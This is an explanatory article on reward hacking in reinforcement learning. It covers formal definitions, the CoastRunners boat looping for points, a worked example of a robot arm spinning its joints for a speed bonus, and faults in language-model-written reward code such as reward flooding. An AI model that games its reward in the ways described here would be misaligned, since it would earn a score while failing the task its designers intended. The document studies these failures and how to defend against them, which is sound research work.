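# Reward hacking by automatically generated reward functions, and the defences against it

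## Reward functions, intended tasks and the spinning arm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score. A rule called the reward function scores what the program does at each moment. Engineers use the method to train walking robots, robot arms, game-playing programs and language models. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score under the rule but does worse at the task the designers intended. People used to write reward functions by hand, but search procedures and language models now write many of them. Engineers have tried to defend against bad reward functions with fixed penalties, randomness in the choice of actions, smaller models, and monitors that watch the program.

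The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state. For a robot arm, that might be the angles and speeds of its joints and the position of the thing it should touch. The agent then takes an action, such as a torque at each motor. The environment moves to a new state, and the reward function produces a single number, the reward. A run of steps from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over the episode is the return. (Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. The sums below leave discounting out.)

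Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. The training algorithm starts with a policy that acts more or less at random, tries it out, and adjusts it so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Over many episodes, this raises the policy's expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

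Nothing in that loop contains the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes the point that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)

 illustrates with a drone: training optimises the reward that somebody implemented, whatever that person imagined it to mean. The drone earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users, and its battery drains to a dangerous level while it does so.

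### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions for the same environment: the given reward, which training uses, and the true reward, which would score the intended task perfectly if anyone could write it down. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the given reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true one. The two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

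J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the work worse.

The worked example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is truly worth 1 but the given reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the second policy is truly worth twice as much. If the given reward counts the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal exists. Omitting things is safe here as long as they are worth less in total than any single thing that stays in. A reward that treats unequal rooms equally can also fail. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a reward that gives 1 per room ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (truly 3).

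If the agent may follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a designer can almost never find a pair of reward functions with no reversals. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reversal always exists unless one of the reward functions is constant or the two put all policies in the same order. This is because expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy visits them, which makes it a linear function of those visit frequencies. Random policies can shift the frequencies a little in any feasible direction. If two linear functions do not increase in the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

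That standard is strict, and it does little to predict whether training will ever make the bad switch. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) objected in *Correlated Proxies* that nearly every reward anyone would use fails it. They also wanted a definition that excludes absurd rewards, such as the negative of the true reward. Training on that reward would lower the true return, but nobody would call it hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable attempt at the task. Their definition starts from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. The given reward must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimising the given reward leaves the true return lower than the base policy's. In their traffic simulation, average vehicle speed correlated well with short commutes under ordinary driving, but optimising speed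 broke the correlation and made commutes worse than under the base policy.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea to training, defining an update as reward hacking if it raises the return under the observed reward and lowers it under the intended one. In every version, a policy counts as a hack by comparison with another policy the same agent could have followed, one that does better under the intended reward but scores lower under the observed one.

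The comparison does not measure harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) complain that theoretical work on misspecified objectives typically fails to distinguish merely suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. A robot that knocks over a vase may leave the room worse off than if it had never been switched on, but the broken vase is not a catastrophe.

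Bad behaviour can also have causes other than a faulty reward. An agent that has failed to learn does badly under both the given reward and the true one. The arm twitches or sits still, the return stays low, and more data, longer training or a larger network may help. An agent can also cause an accident while exploring, when it tries something to find out what happens and the result is bad. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that experiments with its mop and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A sound reward function would give that action a low score, but the first try would already have done the damage.

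Reward hacking can persist even when an agent learns perfectly. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by disabling its own vision. More training will not correct this, and may even cause it. Skalse and colleagues describe runs in which the returns under the true and given reward functions both rise at first, then the true return collapses while the given return keeps rising.

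Telling these failures apart requires a second score that isn't used in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments that each include such a score, a performance function hidden from the agent. The paper classes a problem as one of specification if this function disagrees with the reward, and as one of robustness if the two agree but the agent still does badly.

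### The boat race

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the game's score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

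DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explained the episode as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a goal that an agent rarely reaches by chance. The targets were supposed to lead the boat along the track, but rewarding the boat for hitting them changed which policy was best. Shaping avoids this problem if it is "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent gains reward for moving to a better position and loses the same amount for moving back. Going round in a loop then adds no net reward, whereas in CoastRunners the boat gained reward on every lap of the lagoon.

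The layout of the course mattered as much as the scoring. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such surprises, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) think the boat would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon. Nobody could have found the fault by reading the reward function alone. The collection also includes agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units. The agents left some of those units alive, let the units' shields regenerate, and damaged them again.

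### The spinning arm

The arm in this example is hypothetical, and its numbers are round so that readers can check the sums by hand.

The arm has two joints, a shoulder and a wrist. Each can turn at up to 6 radians per second, a little under one full turn per second. The shoulder swings the whole arm, and the wrist rolls the hand about the arm's axis, like turning a screwdriver, without changing the fingertip's position. An episode lasts 10 seconds, divided into 200 steps, and starts with the fingertip 0.5 m from a target point. The intended task is to bring the fingertip to that point and hold it there without needless movement.

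The reward at each step is

−(distance to the target in metres) + 0.1 × (shoulder speed + wrist speed in radians per second).

The distance term describes most of the task. The speed term is a plausible shaping reward, because an untrained arm may barely move and a small reward for movement gets it started. Although the speed term's weight is only 0.1, the bonus comes to 1.2 per step when both joints are at full speed, more than twice the penalty for being half a metre from the target.

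One policy that performs the intended task moves the fingertip steadily to the target over 40 steps. Its mean distance from the target is 0.25 m, which subtracts 40 × 0.25 = 10 from the return. The shoulder averages 1 radian per second during the movement, which adds 40 × 0.1 × 1 = 4. The arm then rests on the target for 160 steps with zero reward, so the return is −6.

If both joints spin at full speed for the whole episode, with the fingertip at a mean distance of 0.5 m, each step gives a reward of −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, and the 200 steps total +140.

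In the final case, the shoulder reaches the target exactly as in the clean policy while the wrist spins throughout. The reaching still contributes −6, and the wrist adds 200 × 0.1 × 6 = 120, for a return of +114.

| Policy | Return without the speed bonus | Speed bonus | Return | Holds the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reaching | −10 | +4 | −6 | Yes |
| Spinning both joints | −100 | +240 | +140 | No |
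| Reaching with a spinning wrist | −10 | +124 | +114 | Yes |
| Not moving at all | −100 | 0 | −100 | No |

Clean reaching scores higher than spinning without the bonus (−10 against −100), but the bonus puts spinning ahead by 146. This is the reversal in the formal definition, with distance to the target standing in for the true reward. A motionless arm, by contrast, has failed to learn. It scores −100 with or without the bonus, which is also what the spinning arm scores on distance alone.

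Spinning beats clean reaching at any mean distance below 1.23 m, so the assumed value of 0.5 m makes little difference. An arm that could reverse direction instantly would score higher than +140 by shaking its shoulder back and forth across the target at full speed.

The invented arm resembles the one in Gymnasium's *Reacher*, a standard test environment where a two-jointed arm's reward is minus the distance to a target, minus 0.1 times the squared size of the motor torques. The invented arm's reward uses the same weight, but to reward speed rather than discourage effort. Opryshko and colleagues added a hidden button to *Reacher* that gives a one-time bonus of 50 once the arm has spent 15 consecutive frames in a small region. A standard learning algorithm exploited the bonus at the expense of the real task.

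The arm that reaches with a spinning wrist is harder to classify as a hack. Without the speed bonus, it scores −10, the same as clean reaching, so it would not be a hack if only distance mattered. It is a hack because the designers also wanted no needless movement. A hand that spins nearly once a second can spill what it holds or hurt someone nearby, and the distance term doesn't measure either risk.

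Reducing the weight on the bonus does not remove the incentive to spin. Suppose the designers see the arm spinning and halve the weight to 0.05. Clean reaching now returns −8, spinning both joints +20, and reaching with a spinning wrist +52. Reaching with a spinning wrist beats spinning both joints at any weight below about 0.078, and beats clean reaching at any weight above zero. So this obvious fix can turn an arm that visibly fails into one that appears to work.

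An ordinary success test would not reveal the problem. Suppose an arm passes if its fingertip stays within 2 cm of the target for the last second. The arm that spins both joints fails, however high its return, but an arm that reaches the target with a spinning wrist passes, just as one that reaches it cleanly does. Automatic methods for writing reward functions often use this kind of success rate to choose between candidates.

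## How reward functions are generated automatically

A method that writes reward functions needs some way to tell good ones from bad ones. Reading the code won't settle it, because what matters is the policy that training produces. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated the problem in a form that researchers still use. It has four parts: an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm A that turns a reward function r into a trained policy A(r), and a fitness function F, which gives the result an outside score. The reward design problem is to find

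r* = the r that maximises F(A(r)).

The winning reward is the one whose trained policy has the highest fitness, and it need not look anything like F. (Singh and colleagues scored an agent's whole lifetime, learning included, and averaged over many environments. Work on robots usually scores the finished policy in one.)

F is often hard to train on directly because it is only a success flag, which an untrained agent almost never triggers. Even a more informative F can be a poor training signal. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The best of 3,240 reward functions gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. It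 beat every reward function that depended on hunger alone.

The size of that thirst penalty mattered because some of the other rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent did not eat often enough. This is reward hacking, and the search discarded those rewards because F counted meals.

### From weights to programs

Singh and colleagues tried every reward on their list, which is infeasible for a robot with dozens of joints. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used genetic programming, a search that repeatedly mutates and recombines the best-performing small programs. On the same grid, it found better rewards than the exhaustive search had, and adding irrelevant variables slowed it relatively little.

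Google researchers kept the human-written reward terms and searched only over their weights. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018) used this method for robot navigation. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, then used it for four simulated walking and standing tasks, training up to 1,000 agents per task, 100 at a time. A statistical model picked each new set of weights based on earlier results, and F was a simple measure such as distance travelled or height reached. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, tuning the reward weights beat tuning the learning algorithm's own settings by 489 percent with one of the two algorithms used and 64 percent with the other.

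Faust and colleagues knew that a simple measure such as speed leaves out how a humanoid moves, so one told to travel fast might run while flailing its arms, or roll along the ground. Engineers normally deal with this by watching the result, adding a term to the reward and training again. The automated search judged results by a numerical score instead. When the researchers watched videos of humanoids trained to stand up, they saw two behaviours that few people would call standing up. A humanoid trained on the standard reward jumped and fell in a loop, while one trained for height rose steadily to just above kneeling.

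Language models removed the need for a fixed list of terms, though not all at once. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, prompted GPT-4 twice. The first prompt turned a user's request into a structured description of the motion, and the second turned that description into code that set the weights and targets of ready-made terms. The reward had the form

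reward = −(w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …),

where each error is zero when the robot matches its target, such as a desired body height. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy. A planner repeatedly worked out the best next movements under the reward, so the user could see the result at once and ask for a correction. The system handled 90 percent of 17 tasks, against 50 percent for a version in which the model could only call prepared skills.

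This form of reward would have ruled out the original spinning arm. The arm's speed bonus grows as the joints turn faster, whereas no term in this form of reward can be greater than zero. A badly chosen target speed could still make the wrist spin, but the user, who is watching, would see it.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the model wrote unrestricted reward code from a summary of the environment in Python classes. A standard algorithm then trained a policy on that code. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the policies matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards. After each round of training, a user could watch a video and comment in ordinary language. When a four-legged robot lay down the wrong way up, for example, one sentence from the user was enough to get a corrected reward. A user would also catch the spinning wrist this way, but would have to watch one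 video per attempt.

### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) removed the human viewer from the process. A person supplies a task description and a fitness function, and the system then runs by itself.

Eureka begins by giving GPT-4 the task description, which can be as short as "To open the cabinet door", and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. Any existing reward code is withheld. The source code lists the variables GPT-4 can use, often including joint speeds. A careful model could foresee that the robot might spin a joint and add a penalty for it, but the prompt only instructs GPT-4 to write a reward that will help the agent learn the described task.

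The model then writes 16 candidate rewards independently, in case some of the code crashes. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka trains one policy on each working candidate. The learning algorithm optimizes only the candidate reward, so if that reward is higher for spinning, training will push the policy towards spinning.

Next, Eureka scores each policy with F and keeps the candidate reward function whose policy scores highest. For the robot arm that opens a cabinet, F is 1 if the door has moved past a set position and 0 otherwise. For the humanoid, F is forward progress, and for a hand turning an object, it is the number of times in a row that the hand reaches a target orientation. None of the fitness functions that Ma and colleagues list for their 29 tasks includes joint speed or force, so a spinning wrist doesn't lower a candidate's score unless it gets in the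 way of the door.

Ma and colleagues call the last step reward reflection. Eureka requires every generated reward to report its components separately, and it records their values and the fitness at intervals during training. It puts these numbers into the next prompt, with advice to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, to change or drop a component whose value hardly moves, and to rescale a component that is much larger than the others. The model then writes 16 new candidates based on the winning reward. For instance, one early reward for turning an object gained a penalty for rotation speeds above a threshold. As written, the penalty is heaviest just above the threshold and falls to almost nothing for a fast spin.

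Reflection is the only step in the loop where the model could detect the spinning arm from the numbers. In the earlier example, the version with a speed weight of 0.05 reaches the target while its wrist spins. Over an episode, its distance term averages −0.05 per step and its speed bonus averages +0.31. A model that reads these figures could suspect a problem. But the standard advice for an oversized component is to rescale it, and the wrist would still spin with a smaller bonus.

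Eureka repeats the cycle for five rounds and restarts the whole search five times, producing up to 400 candidates per task. Within each search, the prompt keeps only the best candidate from the latest round and the reflection on it. Eureka then outputs the reward function with the highest fitness score. This function is ordinary code that anyone can read, but the procedure doesn't require a person to read it.

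#### What the results measured

In 2023, Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks, which covered 10 kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. On the normalised scale, 0 is the result of training directly on F and 1 is the result of training on the expert reward. The average caps each task's score at 3 so that a few very high scores don't dominate. When Ma and colleagues cut the feedback to the fitness values alone on nine tasks, the average score fell by 28.6 percent, with the largest drops on the more complex robots.

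The 83 percent appears to include ties. Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one group and on 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29, or 83 percent. The comparison also sets the best reward function from a large search against a single human design, and scores both with the same F that guided the search. But the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which probably held Eureka back.

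Results depend heavily on picking the best of several searches. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran a newer version of Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, with a small language model and eight candidates per round. The average run did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. Their setup was weaker than the original, so this does not refute the published results, but it suggests that a typical single run performs much worse than the published best.

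All of these numbers measure F. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match what people want, and in a separate study they replaced the automatic reflection with a person's comments. Comparing a generated reward with an expert's doesn't help much either, because a low correlation could mean a hack or a better idea. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that correlated negatively still scored much higher.

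### Two optimisers and one link to the task

Eureka runs an outer optimiser that searches over reward functions and passes each candidate to an inner optimiser, which searches over policies. Singh and colleagues had already described this as two kinds of adaptation. The inner optimiser maximises the candidate reward without access to F. The outer one maximises F, which is its only link to the intended task besides the task description in the prompt.

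This arrangement does catch some reward hacking. Suppose a search considers three versions of the spinning arm's reward and uses that example's success test as F. Of the policies compared there, these are the ones that score highest:

| Weight on the speed bonus | Highest-scoring policy | Success test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Spins both joints | Fails |
| 0.05 | Reaches the target with a spinning wrist | Passes |
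| 0 | Reaches the target cleanly | Passes |

The search correctly discards the first reward. Selection by F gives the third reward no advantage over the second, and the second may well score higher, because the arm could learn more slowly without the bonus. If the clean third version succeeds in 80 percent of trials when training stops and the spinning second version in 95 percent, the search returns the spinning version, because selection by F removes only the hacks that lower F.

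More search does not fix this. Extra candidates and extra rounds raise F, and they affect unmeasured behaviour only by accident.

### What the successors change

Most later work improves the outer optimiser. Eureka builds each round on the single best candidate from the round before, so one unlucky round can lose a good design. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) summarises several alternatives, including REvolve, which evolves a population of reward functions, and RF-Agent, which explores a tree of them.

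*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards so far and gives the language model three roles. An Explorer proposes unfamiliar structures, a Guardian makes cautious repairs to the current best reward, and an Evolver combines two rewards from the pool. Each round still has 16 candidates. The first round assigns no roles, the second uses 12 Explorers, two Guardians and two Evolvers, and the fifth uses no Explorers. R2E beat Eureka and two other search methods on 14 tasks. On the six tasks with reported normalised scores, it averaged 2.49 against Eureka's 1.46. The arm trained with R2E's reward opened the cabinet every time, compared with 38 percent of the time for Eureka.

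The Guardian is the first component in this line of work whose instructions nearly cover the spinning arm. They include looking for oscillating actions and unbalanced reward components. But a reward enters the pool only if its fitness beats that of the worst member, so a repair that removes a harmless-looking spin could be rejected if it slightly lowers the success rate.

In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study when comparisons between candidate reward functions can be trusted. Their method, RHyVE, pauses training at a checkpoint, copies the half-trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and scores all the copies with the same outside measure. On the cabinet task, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward that gave plenty of guidance, while later ones settled on a reward closer to the task. This is probably because a weak policy never reaches the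 states where the rewards differ, so a search that ranks candidates too early may be ranking them on noise.

Wu and colleagues therefore sometimes train on one reward first and then switch to another. For a set of hand-designed rewards, a short warm-up before the switch raised peak success on the cabinet task from 0.215 to 0.389, and final success from 0.022 to 0.163. Giving the single-reward version extra training, to match the compute used by the checks, raised its peak to 0.339 but left its final success at 0.019. The results varied a lot between runs. Warm-up made no difference to peak success on an easy balancing task, and every method failed at stacking cubes. RHyVE makes the ranking by F more reliable, but it does not check whether the arm is spinning or still.

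Other methods change F itself. In Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt, generated code replaces the human-chosen formula that linked Eureka to the intended task. A language model reads a description of the robot and the task, then writes code to measure success. Three of these evaluators pick the winning reward function by majority vote. Since they receive the full record of states and actions, one of them could in principle measure wrist speed, but the model would have to derive that measure from an objective like "Open the cabinet door".

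*RDA* (2026) describes another option, a Reward Design Agent that examines the robot's movements visually, whereas Eureka uses only numbers. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the agent rates task completion from still frames spaced evenly through an episode. Still frames might reveal a flailing limb, but they show rotation poorly. The example wrist turns at 6 radians per second, so if the frames were one second apart, it would seem to turn backwards by about 16 degrees between frames.

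The same paper, from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, rebuilt 14 of these methods in one framework and compared six of them under equal training budgets. REvolve did best overall, and the rest were hard to tell apart. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped, including simple ones such as summarising the feedback. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most generated rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. The spinning wrist needs a different kind of revision, either removing the speed term or adding something to oppose it.

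The newest systems also let the language model choose among the candidates. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a Eureka-style baseline on GPT-6 Astra, which reads the component statistics and task results, compares the candidates and decides what to try next. A fixed rule that picks the highest F would not reject a candidate for having a speed bonus six times the size of the distance term, but a model comparing the candidates could. Whether it does depends on what it checks for, and this baseline still gives it reward statistics and task scores.

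## Mistakes in the generated reward code

A search can discard a bad reward function without identifying what was wrong with it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treated generated rewards as programs to debug. They read reward functions written by a language model, classified the recurring mistakes, and described them to the model so that it could rewrite its code.

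Researchers describe three faults in generated reward code. Reward flooding occurs when an agent can collect a small reward repeatedly, and the total outweighs the reward for finishing the task. Misreading occurs when the code uses a variable or an action with the wrong meaning, or refers to a variable that the environment does not supply. Weak shaping occurs when the intermediate rewards are so small that the agent learns little more than it would without them.

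Most of the examples come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal square on an 8-by-8 grid. The environment's own reward is about 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent almost never reaches the goal, so the language model is meant to add rewards for progress towards it.

### The three faults in code

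One generated reward for DoorKey-8×8 added 0.02 for every forward step. The agent trained with it walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5 percent of episodes.

Wang and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward of r at every future step worth r ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100r, in total. One lap round the edge of a 3-by-3 block of squares takes eight forward steps and four turns, so the agent earns 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 in 12 steps, an average of 0.0133 per step. Circling indefinitely is therefore worth about 1.33. The time limit on an episode lowers this, but only slightly until the end is near. Reaching the goal is worth about 1 and ends the episode, so even an agent next to the goal earns more by turning away and circling, and more training would not have fixed this.

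Flooding can also trap an agent when finishing the task is the best policy. Another generated function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step on which the agent held the key with the door still shut. Holding the key indefinitely is worth about 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the agent has learned to reach a goal ten steps beyond the door, opening the door is worth more, at 0.25 + 0.99¹⁰ × 1, or about 1.15. But an agent that has not yet found the goal gets only the 0.25 for opening the door, so it learns to keep holding the key and leave the door shut.

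Misreadings are harder to spot. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, action 1 turns it right and action 2 moves it forward. The language model sometimes misread these numbers as compass directions. A function meant to reward travel in direction 0 then rewards the agent for turning left on the spot. The agent can do this forever, so a misreading can also cause flooding.

A mistake in the reward code can also look like weak shaping. Wang and colleagues ran each new function on dummy inputs and had the model try again if the function crashed. But the functions printed in their paper look up each variable with a fallback value in case it is missing. If the model invents a variable name, the function uses the fallback value every time instead of crashing, and never adds the bonus that depends on that variable.

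How often generated reward code contains errors depends a good deal on the prompt. In *Text2Touch* (2025), a project on robot hands that manipulate objects by touch, Eureka's original prompt frequently led to syntax errors and mismatched variable types. The environment had more than 70 variables, compared with about 10 in Eureka's examples. Listing every available variable in the prompt greatly reduced the failures. Wang and colleagues found no invented variables or invalid action numbers once their prompt described the interface completely. Their automatic check is limited, though, because a valid action number can still refer to the wrong action.

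Extra description doesn't always help. The MiniGrid rewards could also use short text messages about events, such as the agent picking something up. In five-seed runs on KeyCorridor, a harder task that adds navigation along a corridor, removing these messages raised success from 55.2 to 86.8 percent. Some messages were about progress with irrelevant objects, and the model seems to have written bonuses for them.

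Weak shaping is the least certain of the three categories. When an agent learns nothing from a bonus, the bonus may be too small or the agent may have failed for some other reason, and its behaviour looks the same either way.

Wang and colleagues audited 49 generated functions. They labelled 23 as flooding, 17 as misreadings and nine as other categories. Misreadings were the main failure in MiniGrid, while flooding was the main failure in continuous control, which covers robot arms and walking machines. When another language model labelled the same functions, 32 of the 34 it labelled as flooding or misreading matched the researchers' labels, but its accuracy across all categories was 71 percent. The reference labels were the researchers' own, so the counts show which faults recur but not how often generated rewards fail in general.

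### What refinement repaired

The main experiment covered 13 environments, nine from MiniGrid and four from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote the rewards, and PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained the agents. In the one-shot version, the model wrote a reward once. In the refined version, an agent first practised on the reward for 500 episodes in MiniGrid or 200 in MuJoCo. The model then received its code, the success rate, the mean reward, any automatic warnings and a list of common faults, and wrote a new function. This could happen up to three times before a new agent trained from scratch, for 3,000 episodes in MiniGrid.

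These are the average success rates, in percent, for six of the MiniGrid tasks, each over ten random seeds:

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
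| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best with no added reward. On BlockedUnlockPickup, no approach worked. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, one-shot rewards raised the success rate from 65.0 to 77.0 percent, and refinement brought no further gain, with a success rate of 73.7 percent.

The one-shot average of 58.3 percent for DoorKey-8×8 is a little misleading, because hardly any of the reward functions scored near it. The standard deviation was 47 points, close to the largest possible for that average, so most functions must have worked either nearly always or hardly ever. Almost all of the variation came from which function the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues retrained agents on one function with different seeds, the standard deviation was 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 when they kept the seed and changed the function.

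The list of common faults supplied during refinement, alongside feedback from training, seems to account for much of the jump from 58.3 to 97.6 percent. Extra training time was not the cause, since agents without shaping reached only 4.7 percent with the same total number of episodes. With the training numbers alone, refinement reached 68.6 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5 percent on KeyCorridor. With the numbers and the list, but no warnings about the particular run, it reached 87.6 and 70.7 percent. Simply writing three functions and keeping the best gave 92.3 and 60.1 percent.

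Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison in which the one-shot prompt contained the same interface description and the same advice about faults as the refinement prompt. They tested three language models (Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) on the two tasks, and none of the six differences between one-shot and refined rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling the model about the faults before it writes the reward may be nearly as good as correcting the reward afterwards.

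The printed example of a successful repair also supports this. It begins with the key-holding function described above, which produced 29 percent success in practice. Later versions produced 67 and 78 percent, and the final agent reached 99 percent. None of these success rates would have triggered an automatic warning under the published thresholds. The model was given the general advice against per-step bonuses, and it deleted the bonus for holding the key.

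The final function is simpler than its description suggests. Wang and colleagues list code that tracks how far across the grid the agent has gone as one of the improvements. The printed function stores that distance but adds no reward for it. Its only terms are 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the door, and a penalty of 0.05 per step once the agent has stayed on one square for more than 60 steps.

### The flooding detector and its false alarms

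One of the automatic warnings targets reward hacking and fires if the mean total reward per episode is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 0.2. The circling agent easily meets this condition. At 5 percent success, reaching the goal contributes only about 0.05 to its mean reward, and 23 forward steps supply the rest.

High reward with low success, which the rule treats as a sign of hacking, can equally be a sign of unfinished learning. Under the repaired function, which gives one-time bonuses of 0.2 and 0.3, an agent that fetches the key and opens the door in every episode, but so far reaches the goal in only 10 percent of them, averages a reward of about 0.6. The detector flags this agent even though it is learning as intended and the reward is sound. The detector can also miss real flooding. It would have missed the flooding with the key-holding function, because the 29 percent success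 rate is above the limit.

In one test, Wang and colleagues removed the detector and reran the whole process with three seeds. Success on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 percent. They suggest that false alarms had led the model to rewrite rewards that already worked.

This is weak evidence. The same test also removed a detector for stalled learning, which needs more than 1,000 practice episodes before it can fire and so never fired in these runs. Removing it should have changed nothing, yet success on KeyCorridor fell from 71 to 18 percent. Removing the detector for weak shaping also gave 100 percent. The complete system scored anywhere from 35 to 87 percent on this task in different sets of runs. When Wang and colleagues varied the reward threshold, using five seeds, the setting that should raise more alarms scored 74 percent and the one that should raise fewer scored 48 percent. If false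 alarms were hurting performance, the first setting should have done worse. With so few seeds, none of these differences is strong evidence about the detector.

The detector always raised a false alarm on simulated running and hopping. These tasks have no success test, so the recorded success rate is always zero, while the mean reward on the running task is around 2,000. In response to the alarms, the model removed useful terms from its rewards. Wang and colleagues replaced the detector's rule with one that checks whether the return is falling or has stopped rising. This removed the false alarms but did not reliably improve the agents. The two-legged runner averaged 2,215 with the new rule and 2,040 with the old one, a difference well within the noise, and the hopper's average was lower with the new rule.

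### Shaping that cannot flood

A detector can only find flooding after some training has taken place. Potential-based shaping, under which the CoastRunners boat would have gained nothing from its laps, prevents it in advance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out its exact form. Choose a function Φ that assigns every state a number, its potential. Then, whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

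F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the environment's own reward, where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with this addition exactly when it is optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the original reward, any other transformation may change which policies are best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

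The reason is easiest to see without discounting, with γ = 1. Suppose an agent goes round a loop from A to B to C and back to A. The added rewards are

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of a bonus that lacks this balance. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100, and loses 1 for every ordinary move. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gains 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. With no time limit, it can collect more than 100 by repeating this and never reaching the goal. In the potential-based version, the potential rises by 3 from each position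 to the next. A move back then loses 1 + 3 = 4, so going forward and back loses 2, as it did without the bonus. The example comes from a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

With discounting, the cancellation works over the whole run and not over each loop. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the sum of the added rewards over T steps as

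γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

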